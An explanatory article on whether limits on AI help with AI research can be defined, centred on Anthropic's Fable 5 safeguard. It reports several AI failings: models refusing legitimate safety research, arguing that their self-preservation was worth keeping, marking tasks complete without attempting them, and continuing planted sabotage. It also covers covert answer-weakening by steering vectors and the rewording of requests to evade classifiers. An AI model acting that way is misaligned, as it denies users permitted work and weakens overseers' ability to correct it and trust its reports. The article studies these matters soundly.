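# Can limits on AI help with AI research be defined and enforced?

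## What such a restriction must tell apart

A restriction on AI research assistance limits how far an AI model may help people build other AI models. Companies write such restrictions into their terms of service and the software around their models, and lawmakers have begun to propose them. In June 2026, the American AI company Anthropic released its model Claude Fable 5 with safeguards that limit its help with "frontier LLM development", a phrase that *If Claude Fable stops helping you, you'll never know* (Willison, 2026) quotes from the model's documentation. An LLM is a large language model, the kind of program behind chatbots and coding assistants, and "frontier" means the most capable ones at the time.

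Nearly all machine-learning work uses the same code, mathematics and advice, and nobody wants to stop most of it. Students train small models for coursework, hospitals adapt existing models to their own records, and safety researchers study how models fail. These are examples of ordinary machine-learning work, which means training, fine-tuning, testing or studying models for purposes that a restriction does not aim to stop. Whether a rule can allow this work and still catch the rest depends on what an enforcer can know when a request arrives and on what the rule is for.

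### How developers build a language model, and where AI helps

In pretraining, the first stage of training, developers gather a large body of text, split it into tokens (words or pieces of words), and adjust the model's parameters, the numbers that determine its output, until it predicts the next token well. They track progress with the loss, which falls as the predictions improve. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, describes the loss as a measure of how well a raw model compresses the information in text. The small, fully open model documented in *ZGCM-1* (ZGCM Team, 2026) gives a sense of scale. It has 7.39 billion parameters and was pretrained on about 4.2 trillion tokens, then on another 0.6 trillion in an intermediate stage with more reasoning material and longer documents.

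A freshly pretrained model contains a lot of knowledge but behaves unreliably. *Frontier Mitigations* (2025), a report from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of AI developers, notes that such a model may not follow instructions and has no built-in safety protocols. Developers correct both problems in post-training, first by training the model on examples of good answers, including refusals, and then by using reinforcement learning, which rewards some answers over others. Fine-tuning means training an existing model further, usually on a much smaller set of examples, and anyone can do it to a model whose parameters are free to download.

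Developers also evaluate models throughout this work. The ZGCM builders had a set of 2,503 short test items that took two or three minutes to run, so they could check each experimental version and adjust their approach. All of this work depends on computing infrastructure: chips, storage, networks, and the software that divides one training job among many chips.

AI assistants now help with every part of this, though unevenly. The ZGCM Team reports that agents (AI models that carry out long tasks with software tools) wrote scripts to clean the training data, then inspected the results and revised the scripts. The agents also launched training jobs, read the logs and diagnosed failures. In March, *PostTrainBench* (2026) found that the best agent could post-train raw models to an average score of 23.2 percent, compared with 51.1 percent for versions that the models' own developers had post-trained.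 By October, *Athanor* (2026) described a system in which an agent diagnoses a raw model's weaknesses, runs training experiments at scale and uses the results to refine its training recipe.

The most vivid examples come from ordinary engineering. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* describes a routine upgrade that began crashing tens of thousands of training jobs. An engineer gave Claude some text and access to the computers. In about two hours, Claude traced the crashes to one obscure debugging setting and confirmed a fix, which would normally have taken people two to three days.

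Agents appear to have less autonomy in choosing what to build than in carrying out the work. Nine of the ZGCM project's core contributors rated their agents' autonomy on a five-level scale, and the team settled on level four for running experiments and for deployment, but only level two for designing the model's architecture or its learning algorithm. These ratings are one team's impressions, but OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) shows a similar pattern in its usage data. Help with technical problems and the monitoring of training runs grew markedly between January and August, while high-level planning remained a minimal share of what agents wrote.

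A restriction is hard to draft because AI helps most with debugging, monitoring and running experiments, which are tasks that beginners' projects share with those of frontier laboratories. The stages of model development don't offer natural boundaries either. The research group Epoch AI considered sorting its list of more than sixty AI research tasks by stage, but decided against it. Its paper *Toward an O*NET for AI R&D* (2026) explains that some tasks, such as writing code for experiments, would have appeared under several stages, and others would not have fitted any stage well.

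### First-order and second-order capability

A first-order capability is the ability to do harm directly, such as by writing working attack code against a hospital's network. A second-order capability is the ability to make the thing that does the harm, as a machine tool makes weapon parts. A model has this second kind if it can help somebody train another model that then writes the attack code.

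A request for attack code usually contains something suspicious, such as a target, a vulnerability or a way to avoid detection, but a request for second-order help, such as help with training a model, may not. The dangerous model does not exist yet, and whether it ever will depends on later choices, such as what data goes in and who gets the finished model. Yet the stakes can be much higher, because a piece of attack code serves for one sort of attack, while a capable model without safeguards can keep producing new attacks for as long as somebody runs it. The problem is hard roughly because the argument for restricting second-order help can be strong even when the individual request looks harmless.

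### Three aims

People who favour such restrictions want at least three different things, and they often fail to distinguish them. For example, the Anthropic passage that Willison quotes begins with the ability of recent models to speed up their own development, but its next sentence is about customers who use Claude to build competing models.

One aim is to slow AI progress in general. The Decoder reports that Anthropic wants the world to "have the option to slow or temporarily pause frontier AI development". A rule with this aim has to bind the leading AI companies, including the one that owns the assistant, because they use the assistant so heavily in their own research. Anthropic estimates that Claude led about 26 percent of the company's AI research and development work in August 2026, according to *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (IT之家, 2026). A limit on customers alone would not restrict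 this internal use.

Developers may also respond to a general slowdown by shifting resources from one model to another. In August 2026 OpenAI moved work on its strongest model, Astra, into higher-security research environments. The following week it assigned 59.2 percent fewer chips to reinforcement learning on Astra-class models, but increases for other models offset about 85 percent of that reduction. A slowdown might also restrict work that its supporters want more of, such as safety research, since OpenAI argues that an automated AI researcher can also be an automated safety researcher.

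Denying help to rivals is a different aim. In 2026, the evaluation group METR studied how much AI was speeding up work inside Anthropic, and Anthropic then deleted most of the evidence that the evaluators had found most informative. The deletions were "aimed at removing confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers", according to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). This aim concerns competitive position, so it applies to rivals with excellent safeguards as much as to those with none.

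The remaining aim is to stop a model from helping to build less restricted models, meaning ones with weaker safeguards than its own. The new model's size and market position matter little here. The Frontier Model Forum notes that harmful fine-tuning can undo a model's safety training, sometimes with just dozens of examples. Somebody who does that to a free model barely advances the frontier and may not compete with anyone. A restriction against less restricted models would still have to cover that person, though one meant to slow progress or hold back rivals could reasonably ignore them.

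### Four tests and one request

A rule can sort requests by their object or task, a measurable threshold, who is asking, or the purpose. Each test needs different information.

Suppose a user gives an AI a script that fine-tunes a language model across 64 chips and says the script freezes whenever it tries to save its progress. This is a common bug. Each chip holds only a piece of the model, so saving it means collecting the pieces from all of them. The script runs the collecting step on the first chip alone, so the other 63 never send their pieces and the job hangs. The fix is to run that step on every chip and have just one of them write the file.

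Four people could send this request.

| Sender | What the script trains | What becomes of the model |
|---|---|---|
| Student | A small open model, for a thesis on question answering | It stays on the university's computers |
| Hospital | An open model that summarises patients' records | The hospital's staff use it |
| Safety researcher | A model that no longer refuses, so that its dangerous abilities can be measured | It stays on a secured server |
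| Developer | A powerful model with no safeguards | Anyone can download it |

The request and its correct answer can be identical in all four cases. The script loads its model and data from files, and the file names need not indicate what the files contain.

A test based on the task is attractive because it needs only the text. A safeguard classifier, a separate system that reads requests or answers and blocks or reroutes those it judges prohibited, can apply this test instantly. But here the classifier has to treat all four people alike. A rule that covers software for training across many chips would restrict the student as well as the developer, while a rule that covers only pretraining would restrict neither. More context would help, and the Frontier Model Forum lists conversation history and past interactions among the things detection systems can examine. It also warns that people can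 get around classifiers by splitting a task into harmless-looking steps or spreading it over several accounts.

A threshold requires a measurement, and an assistant that sees only a script cannot observe the training run. Even if it could, a threshold set near the amount of computation used in pretraining would miss all four senders, unless it also counted the computation that went into the model they started from. A common rule of thumb puts training at six operations per parameter per token, which gives roughly 2 × 10²³ operations for the pretraining of ZGCM-1. Fine-tuning the same model on 100 million tokens would take about 4 × 10¹⁸, some fifty thousand times less. A threshold of 10²⁶ operations would miss even most of the Claude models released in 2026, which took less than that to train, according to Anthropic's chief science officer, cited in Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude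 training with OpenAI's* (2026). A threshold could instead use pretraining loss, but that does not depend on the reinforcement learning stage, as Kaplan notes, so a limit on loss alone would not reflect changes a developer makes in that stage.

A threshold can also apply to effects. *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026) describes one in Anthropic's safety policy. It is met when overall progress is twice as fast as the best sustained rate before AI contributed much, plausibly because AI is automating the research. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that a METR team spent 11 weeks estimating this speed-up, using internal data and interviews with about 15 employees. The team estimated roughly a doubling, with a range from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on how the benchmarks are analysed. That may be precise enough to trigger a company-wide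 policy, but it doesn't help in deciding whether to fix a particular script.

An enforcer who sorts by person needs proof of identity and some reason to trust it. The hospital would have little difficulty providing these. The safety researcher might also pass, at least with a known employer. The Frontier Model Forum describes giving verified researchers versions of a model with less refusal training. A student with a personal account has less evidence to offer. The developer may be a properly registered company with no record of misconduct, and an identity check alone would not stop it. Verified users can also share what they receive or lose control of their accounts.

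Most people would want to ask about a request's purpose, but that is the hardest thing to find out because the sender can lie. Fine-tuning data would be better evidence. A company that runs the fine-tuning on its own computers can screen the data, or compare the model's safety before and after. Neither check is possible when the assistant only repairs a script that will run elsewhere. In the table, the safety researcher and the developer both want a model that does not refuse, but they differ in who will have access to it afterwards. An enforcer would therefore need to know who will control the model as well as why it is being made.

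### What "coherent" means

A restriction is coherent, in the sense used from here on, if it meets three conditions.

People must be able to decide whether a request is restricted from the information available when it arrives. Two enforcers with the same facts should usually reach the same answer, and the person asking should be able to predict it. A rule that depends on what eventually happens to the model may justify a penalty, but an assistant can't use it to decide whether to answer.

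The sorting must also match the stated risk, because the same rule can serve one of the three aims well and another badly. For example, a list of named competitors is a sensible way to deny help to rivals, but it is a poor way to prevent less restricted models, since it leaves out anyone who strips the safeguards from a free model at home.

Finally, enforcement must prevent more harm than it causes. Suppose, for illustration, that 100 requests in a million come from people the rule is meant to stop, and that a classifier catches 90 percent of those while wrongly flagging 1 percent of the others. It would block 90 dangerous requests and about 10,000 legitimate ones. That might still be justified if the harm is severe enough, but it depends on how much the AI's help would have mattered to the people who made those 90 requests.

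METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026) provides a little evidence on that, from a task close to the example. In its pilot, people were randomly assigned either Fable 5 or the older Opus 4.6 and spent eight hours making a fine-tuning script run faster. Those with Fable 5 reached the other group's eight-hour result after about 4.4 hours. On this task, a rule that moved someone from the newer model to the older one would delay them by about three and a half hours, whether they were the student or the developer. If the same ratio held over a year-long project, the delay would be months, but a pilot on a single script cannot establish that it would hold.

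## Anthropic's limits on frontier model development in Claude Fable 5

Anthropic has used two versions of its restriction on frontier LLM development. The first came with Claude Fable 5, which went on general release on 9 June 2026, and lasted less than two days. Fable 5 has the same underlying model as Claude Mythos 5, a version with fewer safeguards that Anthropic offered only to a small group of vetted partners. Anthropic's launch announcement, *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (2026), explained that questions on some topics would go to an older and less capable model, Claude Opus 4.8. The company expected its safeguards to trigger in fewer than 5 percent of sessions and admitted that they would sometimes catch harmless requests.

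The topics in the announcement were cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, and distillation, which means training one model on the outputs of another. Anthropic promised to tell users whenever one of these caused a switch. It disclosed the limits on frontier LLM development on page 13 of the system card, its report on a model's safety tests. Understanding AI's *Anthropic’s Fable is the most locked-down public model we’ve ever seen* reports that users would not be told when those limits applied.

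### The hidden version

Anthropic soon replaced the original passage, but the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz quoted it at length in *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*. In it, Anthropic described a detector that would pick out requests aimed at frontier LLM development. The software would then weaken Claude's answers to those requests without switching to another model, and Anthropic gave three examples of how it could do this.

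Prompt modification is the simplest method. Anthropic's software can change the text of a request before it reaches the model, for instance by adding an instruction to keep the advice general, and the user sees only the answer.

A steering vector changes a language model's internal computation. As the model writes an answer, each of its layers produces a list of numbers, *h*, which represents what the model has computed so far. Engineers can record these numbers for two sets of examples, say expert and mediocre answers, and subtract the expert average from the mediocre average to get a vector, *v*. In a later conversation, the software replaces *h* with *h* + α*v*, where α sets the strength, and the answers shift towards the mediocre set.

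Parameter-efficient fine-tuning further trains a model by adjusting only a small number of parameters. In a common form called low-rank adaptation, engineers leave a large grid of parameters, *W*, unchanged and train two thin grids, *B* and *A*, so that the model computes with *W* + *BA*. If *W* has 4,096 rows and 4,096 columns, it holds about 16.8 million parameters, while a *B* with 8 columns and an *A* with 8 rows hold 65,536 between them. The thin grids take little compute to train, and the software can apply them to some requests and not others. Developers normally use the method to make a model better at a task, but it can also be used to make a model worse.

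Anthropic estimated that the interventions would affect about 0.03 percent of traffic, or around 300 requests in every million, concentrated in fewer than 0.1 percent of organisations. The estimate includes requests the system would weaken by mistake, so it doesn't show how many of the 300 would come from people Anthropic meant to stop.

If the detector had flagged the script that freezes when it tries to save a model spread over 64 chips, a weakened Claude might have suggested saving less often, which makes the freeze rarer but leaves the bug in place. Language models sometimes give second-rate advice like this anyway, so the user would have had no particular reason to suspect a safeguard. If the detector had ignored the script and Claude had simply made a mistake, a user who knew about the policy might have suspected sabotage.

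### The backlash and the reversal

Complaints began within hours. Nathan Lambert, who builds open models (ones that anyone can download and modify), wrote in Interconnects' *Claude Fable 5 and new AI safety fables* that a model that becomes less intelligent without telling the user is "categorically misaligned AI". He worried that the practice could lead to, for example, a model that quietly manipulates a workplace because it considers the work unsafe. He also said he could no longer trust the best available model for his own work.

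Anthropic's own risk assessment lends some support to Lambert's comparison with misalignment. The system card lists undermining research at other large AI developers as one way a misaligned Claude could cause a catastrophe. Anthropic had therefore treated hidden underperformance at rival laboratories as a danger while deliberately building a limited form of it, a tension Mowshowitz also noticed. Anthropic chose and disclosed this behaviour, whereas a misaligned model would do it unasked, but an affected researcher would still have trouble telling the two apart.

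Hidden limits also make it harder for outsiders to evaluate a model. Critics feared that academics would be unable to benchmark Fable 5, according to Understanding AI. Suppose a university team gives Fable 5 a hundred tasks in training infrastructure and it completes 60. If some of the answers came from a weakened model, the score reflects both the model's ability and how many tasks the safeguard affected, and the team can't separate the two. A visible switch also complicates the evaluation, but the team can mark the affected tasks and report them separately.

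Dean Ball, a former White House adviser on AI policy, was more concerned about the politics. *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5* (Goldman, 2026) quotes a post in which he wrote that the policy "raises the status of the argument that AI safety has been hype" to justify monopolistic behaviour. If people come to believe this, the damage extends to safeguards unrelated to competition. Mowshowitz reports that Ball later took a milder view. Ball thought that Anthropic should have known better but had corrected itself quickly, and that the remaining safeguards were crude but basically necessary.

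Late on 10 June, Anthropic announced that it would make the safeguard visible. It called the original choice "the wrong tradeoff" and apologised. The changelog in Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5 records the revision under 11 June. Anthropic removed a footnote about the alignment of models with the earlier safeguard and dropped a word elsewhere to make clear that the safeguard was "no longer different in nature" from the others, which suggests that the hidden version had been different.

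Lambert credited Anthropic for making the change quickly, but did not think it fully restored trust. The programmer and blogger Simon Willison also welcomed the change, but argued in *Anthropic Walks Back Policy That Could Have ‘Sabotaged’ AI Researchers Using Claude* (2026) that Anthropic should drop this category of refusals altogether. Mowshowitz accepted that Anthropic could restrict this work but objected to the concealment, so a visible restriction gave him most of what he wanted.

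### The visible version

A safeguard classifier now checks requests to Fable 5, and Anthropic tells users when it has blocked one. According to Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Fable 5*, the classifier checks memory, files, web search results and material from connected services as well as the user's latest message. A student who asks for a summary of a folder of papers might therefore set off the classifier because one of the papers describes a training cluster.

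In Claude's apps, a blocked request goes automatically to an Opus model, which answers in the same conversation. A notice explains the switch, and a label names the model that wrote the answer. Opus stays selected for the rest of the conversation unless the user switches back to Fable. The flagged message stays in the conversation and may trigger the safeguard again, so Anthropic suggests editing it before switching back. If users turn off automatic switching, a block pauses the conversation, and they can edit the message or send it to a less capable model.

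The procedure differs for companies that connect their own software to Claude through its API, the interface for programmers. By default, a refused request gets no second attempt. *Refusals and fallback*, Anthropic's guide for programmers, describes the refusal as a normal response instead of an error, with a category that gives the reason, which is "frontier_llm" for this safeguard. If the refusal comes before any output, the response has no content, so a program that doesn't check for refusals might carry on with an empty answer.

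Programmers can ask for automatic fallback instead. The API then records which model took over a conversation, keeps that record for about an hour, and normally sends later requests straight to that model. This avoids paying for repeated refusals, but one mistaken block can move a long coding session to the weaker model even if the later requests would have passed.

According to the June announcement that Mowshowitz reproduces, users who disagree with a block can report it through a feedback command in Claude Code (Anthropic's programming tool), a thumbs-down button in the apps or an appeal form for API requests. Anthropic described these reports as a way to tune the classifiers, but that description doesn't promise that it will review a case and give the sender an answer from Fable.

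Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5.1, a later version of the model, describes verification programmes that relax the life sciences safeguards for vetted people and organisations, and will later relax the cybersecurity safeguards too. These programmes are a form of trusted access, in which a company lifts a restriction for users whose identity and purpose it has checked. They don't cover AI research, so a safety researcher who repeatedly triggers the frontier LLM classifier can send feedback or work with Opus, but can't use them to establish that the work is legitimate.

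Anthropic also charges for some blocked requests. A "frontier_llm" refusal costs as much as any other request with the same input, even if the user receives no output, and an answer from Opus costs extra. At Fable 5's launch price of $10 per million input tokens, a blocked request containing 200,000 tokens of code and notes would cost $2, before any discount for previously stored text. Blocked cybersecurity requests are free if the block comes before any output. Anthropic justifies the difference by saying that, as of September 2026, it had measured few false positives in the categories it charges for.

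The charge is meant to disrupt large-scale attempts to get around the safeguards. But an attacker who tests 10,000 variants of a request, each 1,000 tokens long, would pay only about $100 at the launch price. A million variants would cost $10,000, a modest sum for a company that trains frontier models. The charge seems better suited to discouraging casual or automated probing than to stopping a rich competitor. A legitimate user with a lot of code in the conversation can also pay more for each mistaken charge than the attacker pays for each attempt.

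### Whether a hidden safeguard can be more precise

When Anthropic announced the change, it warned that the visible safeguard would produce more false positives. It argued that people can probe a visible safeguard, so it has to be robust, while a hidden one can have a narrower target.

Suppose a simplified classifier gives each request a score between 0 and 1 and blocks everything above 0.9. If blocks are visible, a determined user can reword a prohibited request until its score falls to 0.85 and it gets through. To catch the reworded request, the company has to lower the limit to, say, 0.8, which also blocks every harmless request that scores between 0.8 and 0.9. If blocks are hidden, the user can't easily tell which wording worked, so the company can leave the limit at 0.9.

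Mowshowitz accepts this reasoning. He compares a visible block to an oracle that an attacker can consult as often as necessary to learn what the classifier catches. He also quotes a user who studies how models work internally and claimed that Fable would help as long as he wrote "for safety reasons" every few words and never used the word "improve". Mowshowitz thought such users were mostly joking, but Anthropic has to guard against this kind of rewording, which people with bad intentions can also use.

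The claim is plausible, but secrecy may have helped less than Anthropic hoped. A laboratory can detect a hidden safeguard by giving the model problems the laboratory has already solved, varying the wording, and comparing the answers across accounts. This takes many attempts, because the quality of answers varies anyway, and it's harder for someone who has never seen the model work at full strength on similar problems. A large rival has the staff and money to try, but a doctoral student probably doesn't. The people least able to discover that a safeguard had affected their work would therefore have been mostly people Anthropic didn't want to stop.

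Hidden errors are also difficult to correct. Users can report a false positive if they see a notice, but without one they have only a slightly worse answer and nothing definite to report. Anthropic would have had to inspect traffic to find its own mistakes. Nobody outside the company could check its claim that a hidden safeguard could run with "very few false positives".

A hidden false positive can also do more harm than a visible one. The user may spend a month on experiments based on bad advice, whereas after a visible false positive they get an answer from Opus or move to another company's product. Comparing the two designs only by their number of false positives will therefore tend to favour the hidden one too much.

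The safeguard may do the most harm to people whose requests it never affects. Even a narrow restriction can have a broad effect if nobody outside Anthropic can tell which requests it covers. Mowshowitz argues that an open downgrade in 0.3 percent of cases, ten times Anthropic's estimate for the hidden version, would do less harm than leaving people nervous about 3 percent of their requests. His numbers are illustrative and not based on a survey, but the comparison seems right.

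It is less clear how much precision Anthropic gave up. In June it expected more false positives for a while, and Andrej Karpathy, a prominent AI researcher who had just joined the company, said Fable 5's safeguards in general were "a little too trigger-happy". By September Anthropic counted this classifier among its most accurate. Either the engineers improved it quickly or visibility reduced its precision less than they had feared.

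### The reason and the trigger

In the system card, Anthropic explains the restriction by quoting section 6.1 of its February 2026 Risk Report. It worries about speeding up the overall pace of AI development, and in particular about helping other developers build systems as risky as its own "without necessarily having commensurate safeguards". It says it is uncertain how severe these risks are.

This worry depends on whether a developer is building something powerful and whether its safeguards are good enough. The classifier responds to the kind of work being done and can't detect either of these directly. Anthropic gave three examples of such work in June: pretraining pipelines, the infrastructure for training across many chips, and the design of chips for machine learning. How much a given kind of work justifies the worry varies a good deal from one developer to another.

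| Developer | Is it building a powerful model with weaker safeguards than Claude's? | Does the work resemble Anthropic's examples? |
|---|---|---|
| Rival laboratory with strong safeguards, building a pretraining pipeline | No | Yes |
| Rival laboratory with weak safeguards, building the same pipeline | Yes | Yes |
| University group designing an experimental AI chip | No | Yes |
| Hobbyist fine-tuning a free model so that it stops refusing | Only if the free model is powerful | No |

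The kind of work a developer does is a fair guide to whether they are building a powerful model, but almost no guide to the quality of their safeguards. Few organisations design their own pretraining pipelines for very large models. Those that do write much the same code to load data and recover from crashed machines, whether they are careful or careless. They differ in work that mostly comes later, such as testing for dangerous abilities and training the model to refuse harmful requests.

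Anthropic could reply that it doesn't need to know whether a rival's safeguards are weak. The phrase "without necessarily having" suggests that the possibility is enough, and a company that can't inspect its rivals might reasonably assume their safeguards are weak. This position is coherent, but it would be more convincing if a rival could escape the restriction by demonstrating good safeguards. Anthropic already makes a similar offer to biologists, although inspecting a competitor's safety work would be far more delicate than checking a biologist's employer.

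The hobbyist's case is harder to judge. None of Anthropic's examples describes removing refusals from a free model, and the frontier LLM classifier probably wouldn't catch the request, though a different safeguard might stop it or Claude might decline it because of its training. This gap is serious if the aim is to prevent every kind of less restricted model. It matters less for Anthropic's stated concern, which is systems with risks similar to Claude's. That concern covers a free model nearly as strong as Claude but not a far weaker one, and the hobbyist's request looks much the same in both cases.

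Even people who do work of the listed kind can't easily predict what will happen to their requests. Anthropic said in June that its classifiers "narrowly target" frontier development and should not affect most AI research, but its examples don't specify a number of chips, an amount of computation or a model size. Read literally, the example of infrastructure for training across many chips covers the frozen 64-chip script, even when a student sends it. The word "frontier" suggests that the limits don't apply to the student, but the script alone isn't enough to tell whether it is for frontier development.

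Behnam Neyshabur, who formerly helped lead Anthropic's work on an AI scientist, complained that the policy would hold back people who use AI to study cancer and Alzheimer's disease. If the classifier is as narrow as Anthropic says, most of them are unlikely to be affected, because they use existing models or train small ones. A group that trains a large model from scratch on medical data is more likely to be affected, because its infrastructure could look just like that of an Anthropic rival.

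Anthropic's wording suggests a motive other than safety. The company defines the "frontier_llm" category as requests that could help develop "competing AI models", which its commercial terms restrict. A heading in the system card refers to the original measures as "competitive use safeguards". Neither phrase mentions the quality of the other developer's safeguards.

Lambert concluded that the measure was far more about protecting Anthropic's market position than about safety. Mowshowitz suspects mixed motives and considers the commercial one legitimate, since a company may reasonably decline to help others copy its product. His complaint that Anthropic presented the restriction as purely a safety measure seems fair. The published evidence can't show how much weight Anthropic gave to each motive, but the trigger fits the commercial one at least as well as the worry about weak safeguards.

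The kind of work matters more for the other half of Anthropic's reason, the overall pace of AI development, because a better pretraining pipeline can speed up progress no matter who builds it or how good their safeguards are. But Anthropic's own researchers build such pipelines too. Jeremy Howard, who heads the research group fast.ai, objected that Anthropic was keeping its best model for its own frontier research while holding back everyone else. Slowing only Anthropic's competitors might reduce the overall pace a little, but it would also widen Anthropic's lead.

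In the same system card, Anthropic judged that the model was not close to replacing its research scientists and engineers, and that AI had not caused a sustained doubling of the company's progress. Outside testers at METR also thought the model probably couldn't fully and reliably automate frontier projects lasting several weeks. Mowshowitz asks, in effect, why a model so far below Anthropic's own threshold is too helpful to share with rivals. The best answer is probably that the threshold is very high. A model can save a competitor weeks of debugging long before it can replace the engineers who do it. The worry about helping rivals is also easier to justify now than in June, because METR's estimate of roughly a doubling inside Anthropic came out in November.

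Anthropic might also have preferred to restrict particular people rather than kinds of work. According to Mowshowitz, it explained after the reversal that its main targets were foreign adversaries, against whom terms of service and account bans are nearly useless. A user with a false name or a borrowed account still has to describe the problem, so Anthropic can look at the kind of work even when it can't tell who is asking. On this account, the classifier substitutes for an identity check that Anthropic can't carry out reliably. It also burdens people who do similar work under their real names.

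### Which models the restriction covers now

Anthropic released Fable 5.1 on 1 September 2026. In the introduction to the model's system card, Anthropic described additional safeguards for "high-risk, dual-use domains", such as biology and cybersecurity, but did not mention frontier LLM development. Readers could easily conclude from this that the restriction had ended.

The support article about switched models covers both Fable 5 and Fable 5.1, and it still includes "a narrow set" of frontier development tasks. Since June, Anthropic has kept training infrastructure and chip design as examples, removed pretraining pipelines, and added kernel development for "certain non-standard chips". A kernel here is a small program that makes a chip carry out a particular calculation efficiently.

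Anthropic removed pretraining pipelines from a list of examples, but that doesn't show it now permits help with them. The new example depends on the hardware, and Anthropic doesn't define "non-standard" in the article. If the term refers to chips outside the usual commercial range, the limit would fit a concern about foreign laboratories that can't buy standard chips. It would also cover a start-up or university group with its own chip. This limit may be easier for a classifier to apply than a test of purpose, since code for an unusual chip often includes the chip's name.

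Blocked requests went to Opus 4.8 in June, but it is now less clear where they go. The support article lists Opus 5 as the fallback for biology and chemistry and Opus 4.8 for offensive cybersecurity, but names no specific model for frontier LLM requests. The guide for programmers says that the recommended fallback varies by model and category, and that some categories have none. It also lists several newer models with safety classifiers, including Opus 5.5 and Sonnet 5.5, but doesn't specify which categories apply to each.

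Fable 5.2 followed on 9 November, and it is unclear whether it limits frontier LLM development. Anthropic mentioned strong safeguards for cybersecurity and biology in the introduction to *Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2* (2026). In *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, the AI commentator Mowshowitz (2026) likewise described the difference between the two models as "primarily" a matter of those fields. Neither rules out a limit on frontier LLM development, which might apply to both models and so not be a difference between them. The limit also went unmentioned when Fable 5.1 was released, although that model did have it.

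The guide for programmers lists Fable 5 and Fable 5.1 among the models with classifiers, but not Fable 5.2. The newer model may work differently, or Anthropic may not have updated the list yet. The restriction seems more likely to continue, since Anthropic would have had good reason to publicise the end of such an unpopular policy. But this is an inference, and a developer who plans to use Fable 5.2 for training infrastructure would be wise to test it on the actual work first.

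## How often safeguards block legitimate AI research

Anthropic says its classifier for frontier LLM development should not affect the vast majority of AI research. Outsiders don't seem to have tested that claim directly. The published tests mostly measure a related problem, how often AI models refuse to help with legitimate safety research.

A model may refuse a researcher's request because of its training, or a safeguard classifier may block a request that the model would have answered. Only the classifier enforces an explicit rule about AI development. A refusal can be an unintended effect of training, as when a model trained to avoid deception also refuses to help with research on deception. Researchers can also sometimes get a model to help by explaining their project, but a classifier just scores the explanation as more text. Evidence on refusals is therefore only an indirect guide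 to how much the rule hinders research.

### Refusals by the model

The most detailed study is *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (Souly, Kirk and colleagues, 2026), from the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models. The researchers wanted to learn whether models would sabotage safety research, and observed the refusals incidentally. They tested Claude Opus 4.1, Claude Sonnet 4.5, a pre-release version of Claude Opus 4.5, and OpenAI's GPT-5. Each model worked as a coding assistant in a simulated AI company. A separate copy of Sonnet 4.5 played the user and simulated the results of any commands the assistant ran.

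The researchers varied the purpose of the work, the method, whether the model to be changed was the assistant itself, and whether the assistant worked alone or with a user. Some purposes were routine, such as making a model better at mathematics. Others concerned safety, such as making a model less likely to preserve itself or to report innocent people for wrongdoing.

None of the models sabotaged the work. An automated grader flagged a few cases, but human reviewers attributed these to grader errors. Sonnet 4.5 and the early Opus 4.5 often refused to help, while Opus 4.1 refused much less and GPT-5 hardly at all. The purpose of the research affected refusals most, and the first two models refused safety-related work far more often than routine work. They sometimes argued that a model's self-preservation was valid and worth keeping, or that changes to a model in public use needed human approval.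 They also objected to helping train themselves, although refusals were about as common overall when the work concerned a different model.

These refusals weren't always final. An assistant working alone sometimes marked a task as complete without having attempted it. Automatic messages then prompted it to continue, and after two or three rounds it occasionally did the work.

The Institute's staff were also refused twice in their own research. Sonnet 4.5 declined to format text because the text described the study's scenarios. In another project, a researcher wanted to edit transcripts so that models under test would report that they were in real use. Sonnet 4.5 agreed only after the researcher wrote a list of questions and answers justifying the work, and the early Opus 4.5 refused even then. These are only two anecdotes, but they show that the behaviour also occurs outside simulations.

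The study is better evidence about which topics cause refusals than about how often working researchers would encounter them. Souly and colleagues chose the safety-related purposes partly because earlier conversations suggested they would produce unusual behaviour. They also told the simulated user to convince the assistant that the task was against its interests. This could make an innocent task questionable. For example, a mathematics project became one about training models to do students' homework. Removing the pressure reduced Sonnet 4.5's refusals but slightly increased those of the early Opus 4.5, so the pressure can't fully explain the refusals.

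Newer models seem to refuse less, but how much less depends on what counts as a refusal. In April 2026, UK AISI's *Evaluating whether AI models would sabotage AI safety research* reported almost no refusals from Claude Opus 4.7 and Claude Mythos Preview across 297 scenarios. By June, AISI was also reporting partial refusals, in which a model presumably does some of the work and declines the rest. These results appear in Anthropic's system card for Fable 5.

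| Model | Cases with a partial refusal |
|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 18.1% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 15.5% |
| Claude Mythos Preview | 14.6% |
| Claude Mythos 5 | 7.2% |

Opus 4.7 and Mythos Preview went from almost no refusals to partial refusals in about one case in six. The Institute had made its scenarios more realistic in the meantime, which may explain some of the change. The rest probably reflects a difference in counting, with April's figure leaving out answers that did only part of the task. Such answers may not be enough for a researcher who needs the whole task done.

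Refusal rates also don't measure whether a model that agrees to help does the work properly. In the June tests, the Institute started models partway through work that an AI had already begun to sabotage. Mythos 5 actively continued the sabotage in 14 percent of cases, compared with 1 or 2 percent for the other three models. A researcher who chose a model for its low refusal rate would have picked the one that continued the sabotage most often. The Institute cautions that this situation may never arise in real use.

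Anthropic ran its own simpler test, using single requests for help with code that had an obvious use in AI safety. Mythos 5 refused less often than any earlier model Anthropic had tested. Fable 5 refused slightly more often than Mythos 5 but less often than the older models. Since Fable 5 and Mythos 5 share the same underlying model, Fable's additional safeguards probably explain the difference.

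This is the closest thing to a published measurement of how much Fable's classifiers hinder safety researchers. The result is reassuring but limited, and it is weak evidence about the frontier LLM classifier. When Anthropic released the system card on 9 June, that classifier weakened answers without refusing any requests, and the card's changelog lists no rerun of the test after the switch to visible blocks. A short request for safety code also has little in common with the training infrastructure that the rule covers. The later card for Fable 5.1 has no separate section on refusals of safety research.

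An older and much smaller experiment suggests that being open about a project's purpose can make models refuse more often. *Saying “for AI safety research” made models refuse more on a harmless task* used 100 items from HarmBench, a collection of harmful requests for testing AI models. It asked four models to rewrite each item as a safe question of the same length and technical level, and ran the task three times on each model with the same settings.

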